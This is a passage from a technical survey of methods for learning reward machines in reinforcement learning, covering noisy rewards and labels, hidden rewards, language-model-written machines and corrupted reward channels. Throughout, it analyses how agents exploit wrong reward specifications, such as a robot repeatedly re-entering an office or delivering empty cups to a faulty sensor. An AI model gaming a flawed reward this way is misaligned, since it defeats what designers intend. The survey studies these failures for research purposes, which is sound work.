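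Rens and colleagues tried this on two small grids. In one, the agent buys a treasure map, gets equipment or hires a guide, and then collects and sells treasure. The optimal value was 9.884, and they set the expert's value to 9. The agent learned the correct machine after an average of 835 membership queries. They also report 509 counterexamples, which is puzzling because each one should add at least one state and the true machine has only five.

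### Advice from a user

In *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021), a user gives the agent advice before it starts. The algorithm, AdvisoRL, is JIRP with a smaller set of candidate machines, and it asks no queries. Each piece of advice is a finite automaton that accepts the label sequences that might earn a positive reward. The learner considers only machines that give no positive reward for any sequence the automaton rejects. To enforce this, the SAT formula tracks the machine and the automaton side by side and forbids positive outputs whenever the automaton is not in an accepting state.

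For example, a user could advise the coffee robot that rewards come only after it gets coffee and then reaches the office. This advice would rule out the any-visit machine. After its first delivery, the robot would infer the one-coffee machine and skip the empty-handed walk to the office.

Neider and colleagues tested AdvisoRL in the office grid on the task of visiting b, d, b and g in order, with 30 runs for each piece of advice. Steps and inference times are medians:

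| Advice: rewards come only after | Steps to convergence | Inference time (seconds) | Average number of inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| no advice (JIRP) | 454,500 | 149.0 | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| b, d | 189,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Even one correct hint cut inference time by more than 90%. Advice that named only the final goal, g, increased inference time, but the agent still converged in fewer steps than it did without advice.

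If the agent receives a positive reward for a sequence that the advice rejects, AdvisoRL discards the advice and infers a new machine without it. Neider and colleagues report that the algorithm quickly eliminated incorrect advice in their tests, but they give no figures. The speed should depend on the mistake. Advice that accepts too many sequences does no harm, since the learner can still find the true machine, but advice that rejects a rewarded sequence forces the machine to assign too little reward to it. If the user wrongly says that only coffee deliveries are rewarded, the robot learns to ignore the mail, and AdvisoRL discards the advice only after the robot delivers mail by accident.

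Correct advice prevents the learned reward machine from predicting more reward than the environment gives. The advice never requires the machine to predict a reward, so the agent still has to find the cases where the machine predicts too little. Neider and colleagues leave advice that does require a reward to future work.

Advice can also help where no counterexample exists. In a taxi task, the agent's observations didn't include whether the passenger was on board. One label occurred exactly when the taxi had delivered the passenger, so JIRP learned a two-state machine that recorded only whether the delivery had happened. JIRP never changed this machine because it predicted every reward correctly. As in the cookie task, the machine didn't help the agent remember what it had done before the delivery. The agent reached the optimal reward only when the advice made the machine keep track of the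 pickup.

### What queries still miss

Membership queries find an error that makes the learned machine give too little reward only if the error lies close to a state the learner already knows and the agent manages to produce the queried sequence. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 5 for bringing coffee to the office after three empty-handed visits. In the table for L*, the row for office equals the row for the empty prefix, so the learner treats one early visit as if nothing had happened and never queries two or three. Only an equivalence query could expose the error. In AFRAI-RL, ordinary training serves as that query. The robot goes for the coffee first during training and has no reason to make three empty-handed visits, so the bonus is as hard to find as the mail was for JIRP.

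Queries can also do damage. L* has to determine what every label leads to from every known state, and in the coffee task with decorations, one of those labels is for breaking a decoration. To answer the queries, the robot would have to break a decoration before it has coffee, while it is carrying coffee and after it has delivered it. Unlike JIRP's robot, it would be breaking decorations on purpose. Rens and colleagues leave how to learn safely in dangerous environments to future work.

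These methods ultimately get every answer from the environment's rewards. AdvisoRL, too, discards wrong advice only when an observed reward contradicts it. None of these methods would help the clutter robot, because its reward is wrong.

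## When the counterexamples themselves are unreliable

The methods so far treat every trace as accurate, so if its rewards differ from the predicted ones, the machine must be wrong. In practice, rewards can vary at random, and the detectors that produce the labels make mistakes. This leads to two kinds of failure.

A false counterexample contradicts a correct machine. Suppose the coffee robot has learned the correct machine, but its detector misses the coffee in one episode. The robot delivers the coffee and records a reward of 1 for an office visit without coffee. JIRP's sample already contains a reward of 0 for the same kind of visit. No machine can reproduce both traces, so the learner rejects the correct machine and can't find another that fits the sample.

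A missed counterexample leaves a wrong machine in place. Suppose the robot enters the office empty-handed under the any-visit machine, but the detector fails to report the office. The label for that step is {}, for which the machine correctly predicts 0. The trace therefore matches the machine's predictions, and the robot keeps exploiting the error.

### Exact matching under noisy rewards

No reward machine can fit two traces with the same labels but different rewards. If the labels differ, a machine can fit both, but only by memorising the noise.

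Suppose one delivery has the labels {coffee}, {}, {office} and earns 1, and another takes one step longer and earns 0.9. A two-state machine can fit both by switching state at every empty label and outputting 1 for the office in one state and 0.9 in the other. Its reward then depends on whether the number of steps between coffee and office is odd.

Each state can output only one number for {office}, so a sample with n different rewards at the office needs a machine with at least n states. If the noise is continuous, almost every delivery earns a new amount, and the machine grows with the sample. The robot can also exploit the machine's new errors. After one lucky delivery worth 1.3, the machine predicts 1.3 for every delivery with the same timing, so the robot may learn to wait and match that timing. Its next delivery earns some other amount and becomes another counterexample.

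### Stochastic reward machines

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, which Corazza, Gavran and Neider presented in 2022 and extended in 2025, replaces each output number with a probability distribution. Two such machines lead to the same optimal policy if their outputs have the same means on every label sequence, so the learner only has to get the means right.

The learner knows a bound ε_c on the noise, for example from a sensor's specification. A trace with rewards r₁, …, r_k is consistent with the machine if

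|r_i − μ_i| ≤ ε_c for every step i

where μ_i is the mean that the machine predicts for that step. The algorithm, SRMI, works as follows:

1. It runs an episode and stores the trace, whether or not the trace contradicts the machine.
2. If any reward is more than ε_c from its predicted mean, it adds the trace to the sample.
3. It tries to fit the sample by shifting the machine's outputs and leaving the transitions alone.
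4. If that fails, a solver searches for the smallest machine whose outputs are within ε_c of all the rewards in the sample.
5. It sets each output to the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards recorded for it, using all stored traces that are consistent with the machine. Then it resets the robot's tables.

Suppose a delivery earns between 0.8 and 1.2, so ε_c is 0.2. The learner starts with a one-state machine that always outputs 0, and the first delivery earns 0.85. The learner can fit this reward by shifting the output for {office} to 0.85, which produces a version of the any-visit machine. A second delivery earns 1.15, so the learner shifts the output to 1. Then the robot enters the office empty-handed and receives 0. No single number is within 0.2 of both 0 and 1.15, so the learner needs a new structure with a second state.

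Step 5 is necessary because the tolerance alone does not determine the means. In an example by Corazza and colleagues, one label earns rewards between 0 and 1 and another between 10 and 100, so ε_c is 45. For the first label, any predicted mean from −44 to 45 is consistent with every reward the agent could see.

SRMI changes the machine's structure only a finite number of times, but it never stops adjusting the outputs. Each adjustment resets the tables, so even a harmless correction erases what the robot has learned.

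### Differences that the tolerance hides

SRMI converges to the correct means only if the noise in one reward can't hide another. More precisely, any two output distributions that fit in the same interval of length 2ε_c must have the same mean. Corazza and colleagues give an example that breaks this condition, with one distribution uniform between 0.1 and 0.2 and the other uniform between 0 and 1. Both fit in the interval from 0 to 1, which has length 2ε_c because ε_c is 0.5, but their means are 0.15 and 0.5. If the first were uniform between 0.1 and 0.9, both means would be 0.5 and the learner wouldn't need to tell them apart.

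In the coffee task, this can leave an exploitable error uncorrected. Suppose a delivery earns anything from 0 to 1, while an empty-handed visit still earns exactly 0. A one-state machine that predicts 0.5 for every office visit is then within tolerance of every reward the robot can receive. SRMI trains on rewards drawn from the machine's outputs, so the robot steps in and out of the office, receives 0 each time, and never produces a counterexample. Using observed rewards for the current state, as JIRP does, would make the empty visits less attractive, but the machine would remain wrong.

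Corazza and colleagues are convinced that a large class of practical problems meets their condition. Even when a problem does, an error can take a long time to detect. Suppose first deliveries earn between 0.8 and 1.2, uniformly, and repeat deliveries always earn 0.79. A machine that treats both alike is contradicted only when a first delivery earns more than 1.19, which happens on average once in 40 first deliveries. Comparing average rewards would reveal the difference sooner, but the learner would first have to guess which deliveries to compare.

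### Mining and farming

Corazza and colleagues tested SRMI in two environments, with ten runs per method. In the mining task, the agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to a market, where the price varies. The farming task rewards planting, watering, harvesting and selling in that order. The field's condition changes at random between good, medium and bad, and its condition at harvest determines the average reward.

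One baseline was JIRP, which timed out in both tasks. The other replays the events of each counterexample until it has several samples of every reward, averages them, and gives the averages to JIRP's inference method. In the mining task it used 20 replays per counterexample and learned more slowly than SRMI. In the farming task it needed only five, but the field rarely went through the same changes twice, so the baseline got stuck collecting samples. SRMI learned the optimal policy in both tasks. When Corazza and colleagues removed the noise, all three methods did equally well, so SRMI's tolerance for noise did not hurt its performance there.

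### Unreliable event detectors

A wrong label can mislead an agent even if its machine is correct. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to there being gold in a cell that holds pyrite. If it counts every event with a probability of at least 0.5 as having happened, its machine moves to the state for carrying gold, and the robot delivers pyrite. Li and colleagues give the robot its machine in advance. If the robot were still learning the machine, this delivery would be a false counterexample.

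Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, learns a machine from such labels. It keeps the probabilities and tracks how likely the machine is to be in each state. Take a coffee detector that is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. Only 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, so most cells can only produce false alarms. By Bayes' rule, a positive reading means coffee with a probability of only

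(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

After one positive reading, the robot therefore assigns a probability of about 0.65 to the machine state for carrying coffee and 0.35 to the initial state. The policy, a neural network, receives these probabilities along with the robot's position.

To infer a machine, Prob-IRM draws ten definite label sequences from each noisy trace. If only the coffee detector is unreliable and it gave the reading above, about six or seven of the ten contain the coffee. Each distinct sequence becomes an example with a penalty. The penalty grows with the number of times the sequence was drawn and shrinks with the number of examples that ended the same way. ILASP, the rule learner that ISA also uses, then minimises the length of the machine's rules plus the penalties of the examples the machine gets wrong, so it can leave a few false examples unexplained.

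However, rare but genuine examples can go unexplained too. To guard against this, Prob-IRM generates extra examples from the paths in its current machine and adds them at a quarter of the usual weight. JIRP doesn't need these extra examples because every new machine must reproduce every stored counterexample.

### When Prob-IRM learns a new machine

Prob-IRM assumes that the environment correctly reports whether each episode ended at the goal, at a dead end, or at neither. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this report. The error for an episode is −log b, where b is the probability that the machine assigned to the actual outcome. Prob-IRM learns a new machine when the average error since the last attempt exceeds a threshold β, which Parac and colleagues set to 0.6. At that setting, the geometric mean of b must be below 0.55. A minimum number of episodes must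 also have passed, and the new machine replaces the old one only if it has a better score in ILASP.

The threshold can leave rare errors uncorrected. Suppose the machine assigns 0.99 to the actual outcome in most episodes and 0.01 whenever it makes a certain mistake. The average error exceeds 0.6 only if the mistake occurs in more than about 13% of episodes. An exploited error soon exceeds that rate, because the robot triggers it in nearly every episode. A machine that omits a better route may be wrong only in the rare episodes when the robot happens to take that route, so Prob-IRM may never correct it. JIRP would revise its machine after the first such episode.

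### How well Prob-IRM works

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with an agent that had a correct handcrafted machine, with ISA, and with recurrent PPO, which uses a recurrent network as its memory. They set the reliability of a positive reading to 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main experiments, only the detector for the first required event was noisy, except in the coffee and mail task, where the detectors for both coffee and mail were noisy.

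| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | matches the handcrafted machine, but learns more slowly | good only without noise | never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail | comparable to the handcrafted machine | good only without noise | fails |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | solves it at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | does not converge under noise | fails |
| Red, green, blue balls | close to the handcrafted machine | good only without noise | much slower |
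| Red before green, blue at any time | matches the handcrafted machine | gets worse under noise | slower, but solves it |
| Red, green, blue, cyan balls | solves it at all noise levels | fails even without noise | makes no progress |

ISA's failure on the last task is weak evidence about the effect of noise, because the agents trained in parallel and added all their counterexamples at once, and ILASP timed out on the large problem that resulted. The weaker result at 80% in the A, B, C, D task came from one difficult set of floor plans.

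When the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine. False readings of coffee and office gradually raise the probability that the handcrafted machine is in its accepting state, and the episode ends once the total probability of the final states reaches 50%. This probability builds up more slowly in the learned machine. So a machine that is correct for perfect labels isn't necessarily the best one for noisy labels.

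With detectors at 80%, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a success without any error shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. If each event is recorded correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others, three events are all recorded correctly 51% of the time, and five only 33%.

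Other tests concerned individual parts of the method:

- In place of probabilities, the agent can count an event as having happened if its probability exceeds a cutoff. With all detectors at 80%, a cutoff of 0.7 worked well, but a cutoff of 0.9 rejected every event and the agent learned nothing.
- Values of β from 0 to 2 made little difference, because Prob-IRM keeps its old machine unless the new one scores better.
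- When the total penalty for unexplained examples was too low, the learned machines were too simple to solve the coffee and mail task reliably. Higher totals gave better results but more variation between runs.
- Linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the simulated detectors in one experiment. Neither Prob-IRM nor the handcrafted machine reached the best policy, and Prob-IRM was only slightly worse.

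An earlier version, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), used tables instead of neural networks. The number of times it learned a new machine varied with the noise level. The current version is more stable, which Parac and colleagues attribute to collecting more traces between checks.

### False evidence and returning errors

Prob-IRM treats every reading as new evidence, even if the robot hasn't moved. In one example from Parac and colleagues, the robot pushes against a wall beside a coffee machine and gets the same positive reading three times. The probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the repeated readings contain no new information.

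Prob-IRM computes the policy's rewards from these probabilities, so a robot could also exploit them by staying in a cell where a detector gives false alarms. The episode's true outcome would raise the machine's average error, but a new machine wouldn't solve the problem, because the fault lies in how the robot combines the readings. Parac and colleagues report minimal practical impact in their experiments. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by training a network to estimate the machine's state, but that requires correct labels during training.

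The learner can also return to a refuted machine, even without noise. Suppose reaching either A or B completes a task, and the total penalty for unexplained examples is 10. Adding a transition for the second place carries a penalty of 6. If A and B have occurred equally often, ignoring one of them carries a penalty of only 5, so the learner keeps a machine that accepts A and ignores B. As the robot reaches B more often, the penalty for ignoring B rises and the learner switches to a machine that accepts only B, then later switches back. JIRP can't repeat a refuted machine, and its convergence proof relies on this. Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice because each switch requires more new traces than the last, reaching about 500 million by the hundredth machine.

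### Labels that are wrong in the same place

Some detectors make the same mistake every time the robot enters a certain cell. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a robot must bring coffee to the office without touching an obstacle. Its detector wrongly reports an obstacle in one cell on the safe route. Apart from empty and repeated labels, the safe route and the blocked one then both produce the sequence coffee, obstacle, office, but the first earns 1 and the second earns 0, so no reward machine fits both.

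Some detector mistakes do no harm. If the robot may bring either coffee or water and the detector mistakes the water for coffee, the machine still predicts every reward correctly.

Verginis and colleagues' agent estimates which events belong to which cell and updates these estimates with every reading. When the estimates have changed enough, the agent discards its machine, tables and whole sample, because the old traces may contain wrong labels. It also loses the correct counterexamples this way. To stop the inference from growing without limit, Verginis and colleagues cap the number of states and fall back on the last valid machine.

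The test used 75 floor plans of real houses, where the robot had to visit a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. The agent inferred a machine on all 75 when it updated its labels. When it didn't, inference took unreasonably long on 12 plans, which were excluded. The median run on the other 63 took 189,900 steps to converge, compared with 40,100 to 48,900 for the agents that updated their labels.

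The agent knows how often its detectors are wrong. In an office task, a detector that always gave the opposite answer worked as well as a perfect one, because the agent could reverse its readings. A detector is useless only if it reports an event equally often whether or not the event occurred.

### Missing labels

Better detectors don't help if no label exists for something the reward depends on, such as the temperature in the earlier hot coffee example. The learner can detect the conflict by comparing a delivery that earned a reward of 1 with one that earned 0, but adding states won't resolve it.

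A method that tolerates noise may hide the problem. With ε_c = 0.5, SRMI can account for both deliveries with a predicted reward of 0.5. The robot then has no reason to prefer hot coffee, even though fetching hot coffee would earn a reward of 1 every time. Random noise and a missing label can produce the same rewards, but the robot can do better by acting differently only when the cause is a missing label.

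In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) infer the missing distinctions from the robot's raw states, actions and rewards. They look for reward conflicts, in which the same action leads from the same state to the same next state but earns different rewards. An optimisation program then assigns a machine state to every step so that all conflicts disappear. It starts with two machine states and adds more if necessary.

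Suppose one coffee machine makes hot coffee and the other makes cold. The program can resolve the conflict at the office by making the reward machine change state when the robot visits the hot-coffee machine. If the temperature depends on something the robot never observes, this method can't reliably recover it either. The method also assumes that rewards are deterministic, so noise in the reward would look like another hidden trigger.

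### Overreacting to noise or tolerating exploitation

A more patient learner rejects fewer correct machines but gives the robot more time to exploit wrong ones. A simple rule shows how much patience costs. Suppose the learner revises its machine only after k contradictory episodes in a row. Noise makes 10% of episodes contradict a correct machine, while an exploited error shows up in 90% of episodes. If episodes are independent, the average waiting times are:

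| k | Episodes until the learner rejects a correct machine | Episodes until it rejects an exploited one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 110 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 3.7 |

Waiting for three contradictions makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer and allows only two or three more episodes of exploitation. This is worthwhile if the only harm from those episodes is some lost reward, but not if the agent breaks a decoration in each one.

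The rule works much worse for errors in the machine that the robot rarely encounters. If the robot takes the path to an error in 1% of episodes, the share of contradictory episodes rises from 10% to 10.8%. With k = 3, the learner then revises its machine about every 890 episodes instead of every 1,110, and most of the contradictions behind each revision are still noise. Collecting more data before deciding can distinguish a real error in the machine from noise, but only if the errors in the rewards vary at random, because averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same every time.

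## When no true reward can contradict the machine

Observed rewards can correct a reward machine only if they come from somewhere other than the machine. JIRP compares the rewards of each episode with the outputs that its hypothesis machine gives for the same labels. Suppose the environment gives no rewards and the robot records the machine's own outputs instead. Then for every step t, with machine state v_t and label ℓ_t,

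observed reward − predicted reward = σ(v_t, ℓ_t) − σ(v_t, ℓ_t) = 0

No trace can be a counterexample, however wrong the machine is.

More training then makes the robot's behaviour worse. Under the any-visit machine, an untrained robot wanders and occasionally enters the office. As its tables improve, it learns to go straight to the office and re-enter it every two moves. If the office is four moves away, the robot visits it 499 times in a 1,000-step episode, for a predicted reward of 499, but never brings coffee. Q-learning has converged correctly to the best policy for the wrong task. If the robot had received real rewards, its first visit without coffee would have contradicted the machine.

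Training on the machine's outputs doesn't by itself make errors permanent. ISA trains this way when it uses QRM and still finds the machine's errors, because the environment reports whether each episode has succeeded. LRM could also keep checking its predictions of the next label, but that check would miss errors only in the reward.

There are three ways to end up without a true reward to compare against:

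- Nobody supplies a reward, and the machine comes from an expert's behaviour or from a written description.
- The agent sees rewards during training, or in some places, but not everywhere it acts.
- The agent sees a reward at every step, but it is a proxy for what the designer wants.

### Machines inferred from an expert's behaviour

An expert's choices can reveal the states of a reward machine even if nobody records a reward. Shehab and colleagues assume an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and so takes every action with some probability and better actions more often. The learner knows the environment's dynamics and the expert's action probabilities in each cell after each label history up to some length.

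The expert's choice depends on the history only through the state of the true machine. So if the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. A SAT solver looks for the smallest machine that gives the two histories in every such pair different states, and a second step finds rewards that would make the expert's behaviour optimal.

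In the coffee task, the expert heads for a coffee machine at the start, for the office once it has coffee, and nowhere in particular after the delivery. These three behaviours require three machine states, which rules out the any-visit machine. The data also rule out the coffee-first machine, because the expert still heads for the coffee after an early visit to the office, so that visit can't lead to the state from which no reward follows. A reward-seeking robot rarely finds this error, but the learner here doesn't have to search for it, because it already knows what the expert would do after every history, including rare ones.

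The histories can be fairly short in practice. For a task of patrolling four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells, the general bound of |M| · u² gives a length of 256, but histories of six labels were enough. They produced 168,341 pairs that the machine had to keep apart, or 7,264 after Shehab and colleagues removed repeated labels.

The method recovers the machine only up to policy equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if the expert would behave identically under both, after every history that can occur there. For instance, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the expert's behaviour. In the block-stacking task described earlier, the true machine gives 1 per step after success and 0 per step after the forbidden arrangement. The smallest learned machine uses one state for both outcomes and gives 6.45 per step in that state. The expert still behaves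 the same way because of the rewards this machine assigns to earlier steps.

This is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. On the floor plan where every route to the office crosses a coffee machine, if only the first delivery counts, an expert behaves exactly as if the task were to reach the office once. The learner therefore infers a two-state machine that ignores coffee. On an ordinary floor plan, a robot with this machine goes to the office empty-handed in every episode, because no reward ever contradicts the machine.

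*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the journal version of this work, extends the results to a learner that has only demonstrations and applies the method to a robot arm and to recordings of mice. Demonstrations are easier to get than a complete policy, but they contain few examples of what the expert does after unusual histories.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* restores a form of refinement by checking machines against the expert's behaviour instead of the reward. Its learner must also work out which cells share a label. It collects many machines that fit the data so far and searches for two routes to the same cell that about half of these machines treat as equivalent. It then looks up what the expert does after each route. If the expert acts differently after one than after the other, every machine that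 treated them as equivalent is wrong.

In a warehouse task with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, more than 150,000 machines fitted the expert's behaviour over three steps. The learner kept 10,000 of them and tested up to 250 pairs of routes at each greater length. When it chose pairs actively, by comparing 100 candidates, it found the correct machine, apart from renamings, in all 15 trials by length 12. Randomly chosen pairs had ruled out almost no machines by length 20. In the patrol task, the active search also cut the memory for the pairs from 24.76 to 0.147 gigabytes and took about half as long.

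Policy data can therefore replace the reward under the strong assumption that the expert is optimal for the intended task and the learner can find out what the expert would do after any history. If the expert has a bad habit, the learner infers a machine that rewards the habit, and more data from the same expert will only confirm that machine.

### Machines written by a language model

A developer can also describe the task in words instead of having the reward machine learned from an expert's behavior. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), the language model GPT-4o wrote reward machines from a text prompt and a picture of the environment. It also wrote the Python code that produces the labels. For each machine state, it wrote a short instruction that the policy receives as input.

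One model generates the machine, a second criticises it, and the first revises it, for several rounds. A person can take the critic's place in any round. Creus Castanyer and colleagues list where this was necessary:

| Environment | Correction by a person |
|---|---|
| DoorKey, BlockedUnlockPickup (grid worlds) | none |
| Craftium (a 3D world like Minecraft) | none |
| UnlockPickup (grid world) | the machine ignored that the agent can drop the key again |
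| KeyCorridor (grid world) | rewards were too rare, so the person suggested rewarding progress through doors and rooms |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | the agent grasped objects without moving them to the target, so the person rescaled the rewards |

A different language model, rather than a human, judged another 1,000 machines written by various open models. It rated machines from larger models correct more often. Such a judge can catch a missing transition, but it works from the same description as the generator and has no observed rewards to compare the machine against.

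At each training step, the agent learns from the sum of the environment's reward and the machine's. With the machine's reward added, it solved three long grid-world tasks on which all the baselines failed, and it learned to mine diamonds in Craftium, where ordinary PPO made almost no progress. But the training algorithm takes the machine as a fixed input and never compares the two rewards, so a contradiction between them doesn't change the machine.

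Adding a true reward to a false one may not prevent exploitation. Suppose the language model had written the any-visit machine for the coffee robot. With γ = 0.9, re-entering the office every two moves is worth 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.26, from the moment of the first entry. Bringing coffee on that entry adds a true reward of 1, for a total of 6.26. If fetching the coffee takes two extra moves, that total is discounted to 0.9² × 6.26, or about 5.07, which is less than 5.26. The robot therefore skips the coffee, even though the environment correctly rewards delivering it.

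Creus Castanyer and colleagues give conditions under which the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. No loop in the machine may have a positive total reward, and the final reward must exceed anything the agent could collect without finishing. In UnlockPickup, for example, picking up the key adds 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by dropping it and picking it up again. A developer can check these conditions before training, and the any-visit machine fails them immediately. The conditions exclude loops that distract the agent from the machine's goal, but a machine with the wrong goal can still meet them, such as one that gives 1 for the first office visit and then stops.

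Of the corrections listed, only the Meta-World one responded to an agent's behaviour. The agent had learned to exploit the reward for grasping, and a person noticed and changed the reward values. Nothing in ARM-FM makes this kind of correction during a training run. Its environments do signal success, so a learner could check, as ISA does, whether the machine reaches its final state exactly when the task is complete. JIRP's exact comparison of rewards wouldn't work, because the machine rewards intermediate steps that the environment leaves unrewarded by design.

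### Rewards that the agent sees only sometimes

A supervisor might reward the coffee robot during the day and go home in the evening. The task is the same at night, but the robot no longer sees what its actions earn. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for such cases, in which a monitor, separate from the environment, determines whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor has its own states and actions, so the agent may be able to switch it on, for example by pressing a button, which may carry a penalty. The agent should maximise all rewards, including those it doesn't see.

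A hidden reward is different from a reward of 0. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes hidden rewards from sparse ones, which the agent sees at every step even though they are nearly always 0. If the robot enters the office empty-handed, seeing a 0 refutes the any-visit machine, but a hidden reward gives the robot no evidence either way. Storing hidden rewards as zeros would create false counterexamples, because a correct delivery at night would then seem to have earned 0.

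The framework assumes a truthful monitor, which either shows the real reward or hides it. JIRP could handle hidden rewards by leaving the reward constraint for those steps out of its SAT formula, so that the machine has to match only the rewards that were visible. The robot can then apply at night what it learned by day, because the machine predicts the same reward at any hour. But the robot can't correct an error that shows up only at hidden steps. If a copy room is open only at night and the machine wrongly predicts a reward for every visit, the robot will go there every night and never find out that it earns nothing.

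Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, call a problem solvable if the agent can eventually see every reward under some condition, and unsolvable if even one reward always stays hidden. In an unsolvable problem, many tasks would look the same to the agent. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore aim for the policy that is best in the worst of these tasks, where every permanently hidden reward has the lowest possible value. The coffee robot would then avoid the copy room. This pessimism keeps the robot from exploiting hidden rewards, but the robot also misses anything good the room might have offered.

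The agent first has to find out which rewards are permanently hidden. Optimism like that of R-max would make it try forever to see them, and pessimism from the start would make it give up on rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some it follows the pessimistic policy. In others it looks for rewards it hasn't seen yet, guided by an upper estimate of the chance of seeing one. After n failed attempts, this estimate is

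1 − e^(−β/n)

where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 3, it is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually loses interest.

With high probability, the policy is close to the best worst-case policy at all but a limited number of steps. The bound on that number is polynomial in the size of the problem and proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. Kazemipour and colleagues show for a simpler problem that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The guarantee applies to rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and nobody seems to have extended it to learned reward machines.

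One experiment shows how an error persists when the reward is hidden. In a small grid, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a treasure chest and −10 for entering certain cells, but it never observes the −10. An earlier algorithm, Directed-E², starts with random reward estimates and corrects them when it observes the true rewards. It could not correct its estimates for these cells, so it kept visiting them. The new algorithm learned to avoid them, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. It did better than Directed-E² on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the rest.

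*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the extreme case, in which the agent never sees a reward, hopeless. In the final version of that paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) train a model on the visible rewards and use it to estimate the hidden ones. A learned reward machine generalises in much the same way. The accuracy of its predictions for hidden steps depends on whether those steps follow the same rules as the visible ones, and no visible reward can show whether they do.

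Many agents receive rewards only during training, so any error left in the reward machine when training ends is permanent. This includes errors that were hard to find, such as the missing mail, and errors that had no effect on the training floor plan but matter on the next one.

### A sensor that pays for empty cups

In the remaining case, the robot receives a reward at every step, so the comparison works, but the reward is wrong. Suppose the robot takes a cup from a rack, fills it at the coffee machine and carries it to the office. The designer wants a full cup. A sensor at the office gives a reward of 1 the first time the robot arrives with a cup, but it can't detect whether the cup is full.

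Suppose also that the robot starts with a machine that matches the designer's intention exactly:

| Label sequence | Intended reward | Sensor's reward | Effect on the intended machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| office | 0 | 0 | none |
| cup, coffee, office | 1 | 1 | none |
| cup, office | 0 | 1 | refuted |

At some point the robot passes through the office with an empty cup and receives 1 instead of the predicted 0. JIRP stores this trace, so it can never return to the intended machine. Learning can then proceed as in the original coffee task, with the cup in place of the coffee. The next counterexamples are an office visit without a cup, a second visit after the delivery, and a second cup. The correct machine can then be built with three states, none of which records whether the cup is full: no cup, carrying a cup, and delivered.

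The algorithm is working correctly. The sensor is deterministic and the labels include everything its reward depends on, so JIRP's convergence theorem applies, with the sensor's machine as the true machine. If the office is four moves from the rack directly and ten by way of the coffee machine, then with γ = 0.9 delivering an empty cup is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and delivering a full one is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the robot learns to bring empty cups.

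The intended machine predicts less reward for an empty cup than the sensor gives. Agents are slow to find underpredictions, so the intended machine may last a long time if the office isn't on the way to the coffee. With better exploration, the agent discards it sooner. L*, for example, would query the sequence cup, office before it proposed any machine with a state for carrying a cup. Advice from a user doesn't protect the intended machine either. If the user correctly says that only coffee should earn a reward, the advice-taking version of JIRP discards this advice as soon as the sensor rewards an empty cup.

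Choosing the machine by a different criterion doesn't solve the problem. Toro Icarte and colleagues discuss learning the smallest machine that mimics the environment's reward signal, and choosing the machine whose best policy earns the most reward. In the cup task, both criteria use the sensor's reward.

### What can be proved about wrong rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that, without further assumptions, no learning method can reliably tell when a reward is wrong. In their model, each state has a true reward, but the agent observes a version that may be corrupted, possibly in the same way every time.

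The proof pairs each task with a mirror image. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an episode has T steps. In the mirrored task, each true reward r becomes 1 − r, but the corruption changes too, so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards as before. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both tasks. If it earns G in the original, it earns T − G in the mirror image. Let B be the most that any policy can earn in the original and W the least. The agent then falls short of the best policy by

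- B − G in the original task, and
- (T − W) − (T − G) = G − W in the mirrored task.

These losses add up to B − W, the difference between the best and the worst policy, so in one of the two tasks the agent loses at least half of that difference. The cup robot has a similar problem, because the sensor would give the same rewards whether the designer wanted full cups or wanted empty ones back for washing. The theorem assumes that every combination of true rewards and corruptions is possible, so avoiding the problem requires knowing more about the task or the sensor.

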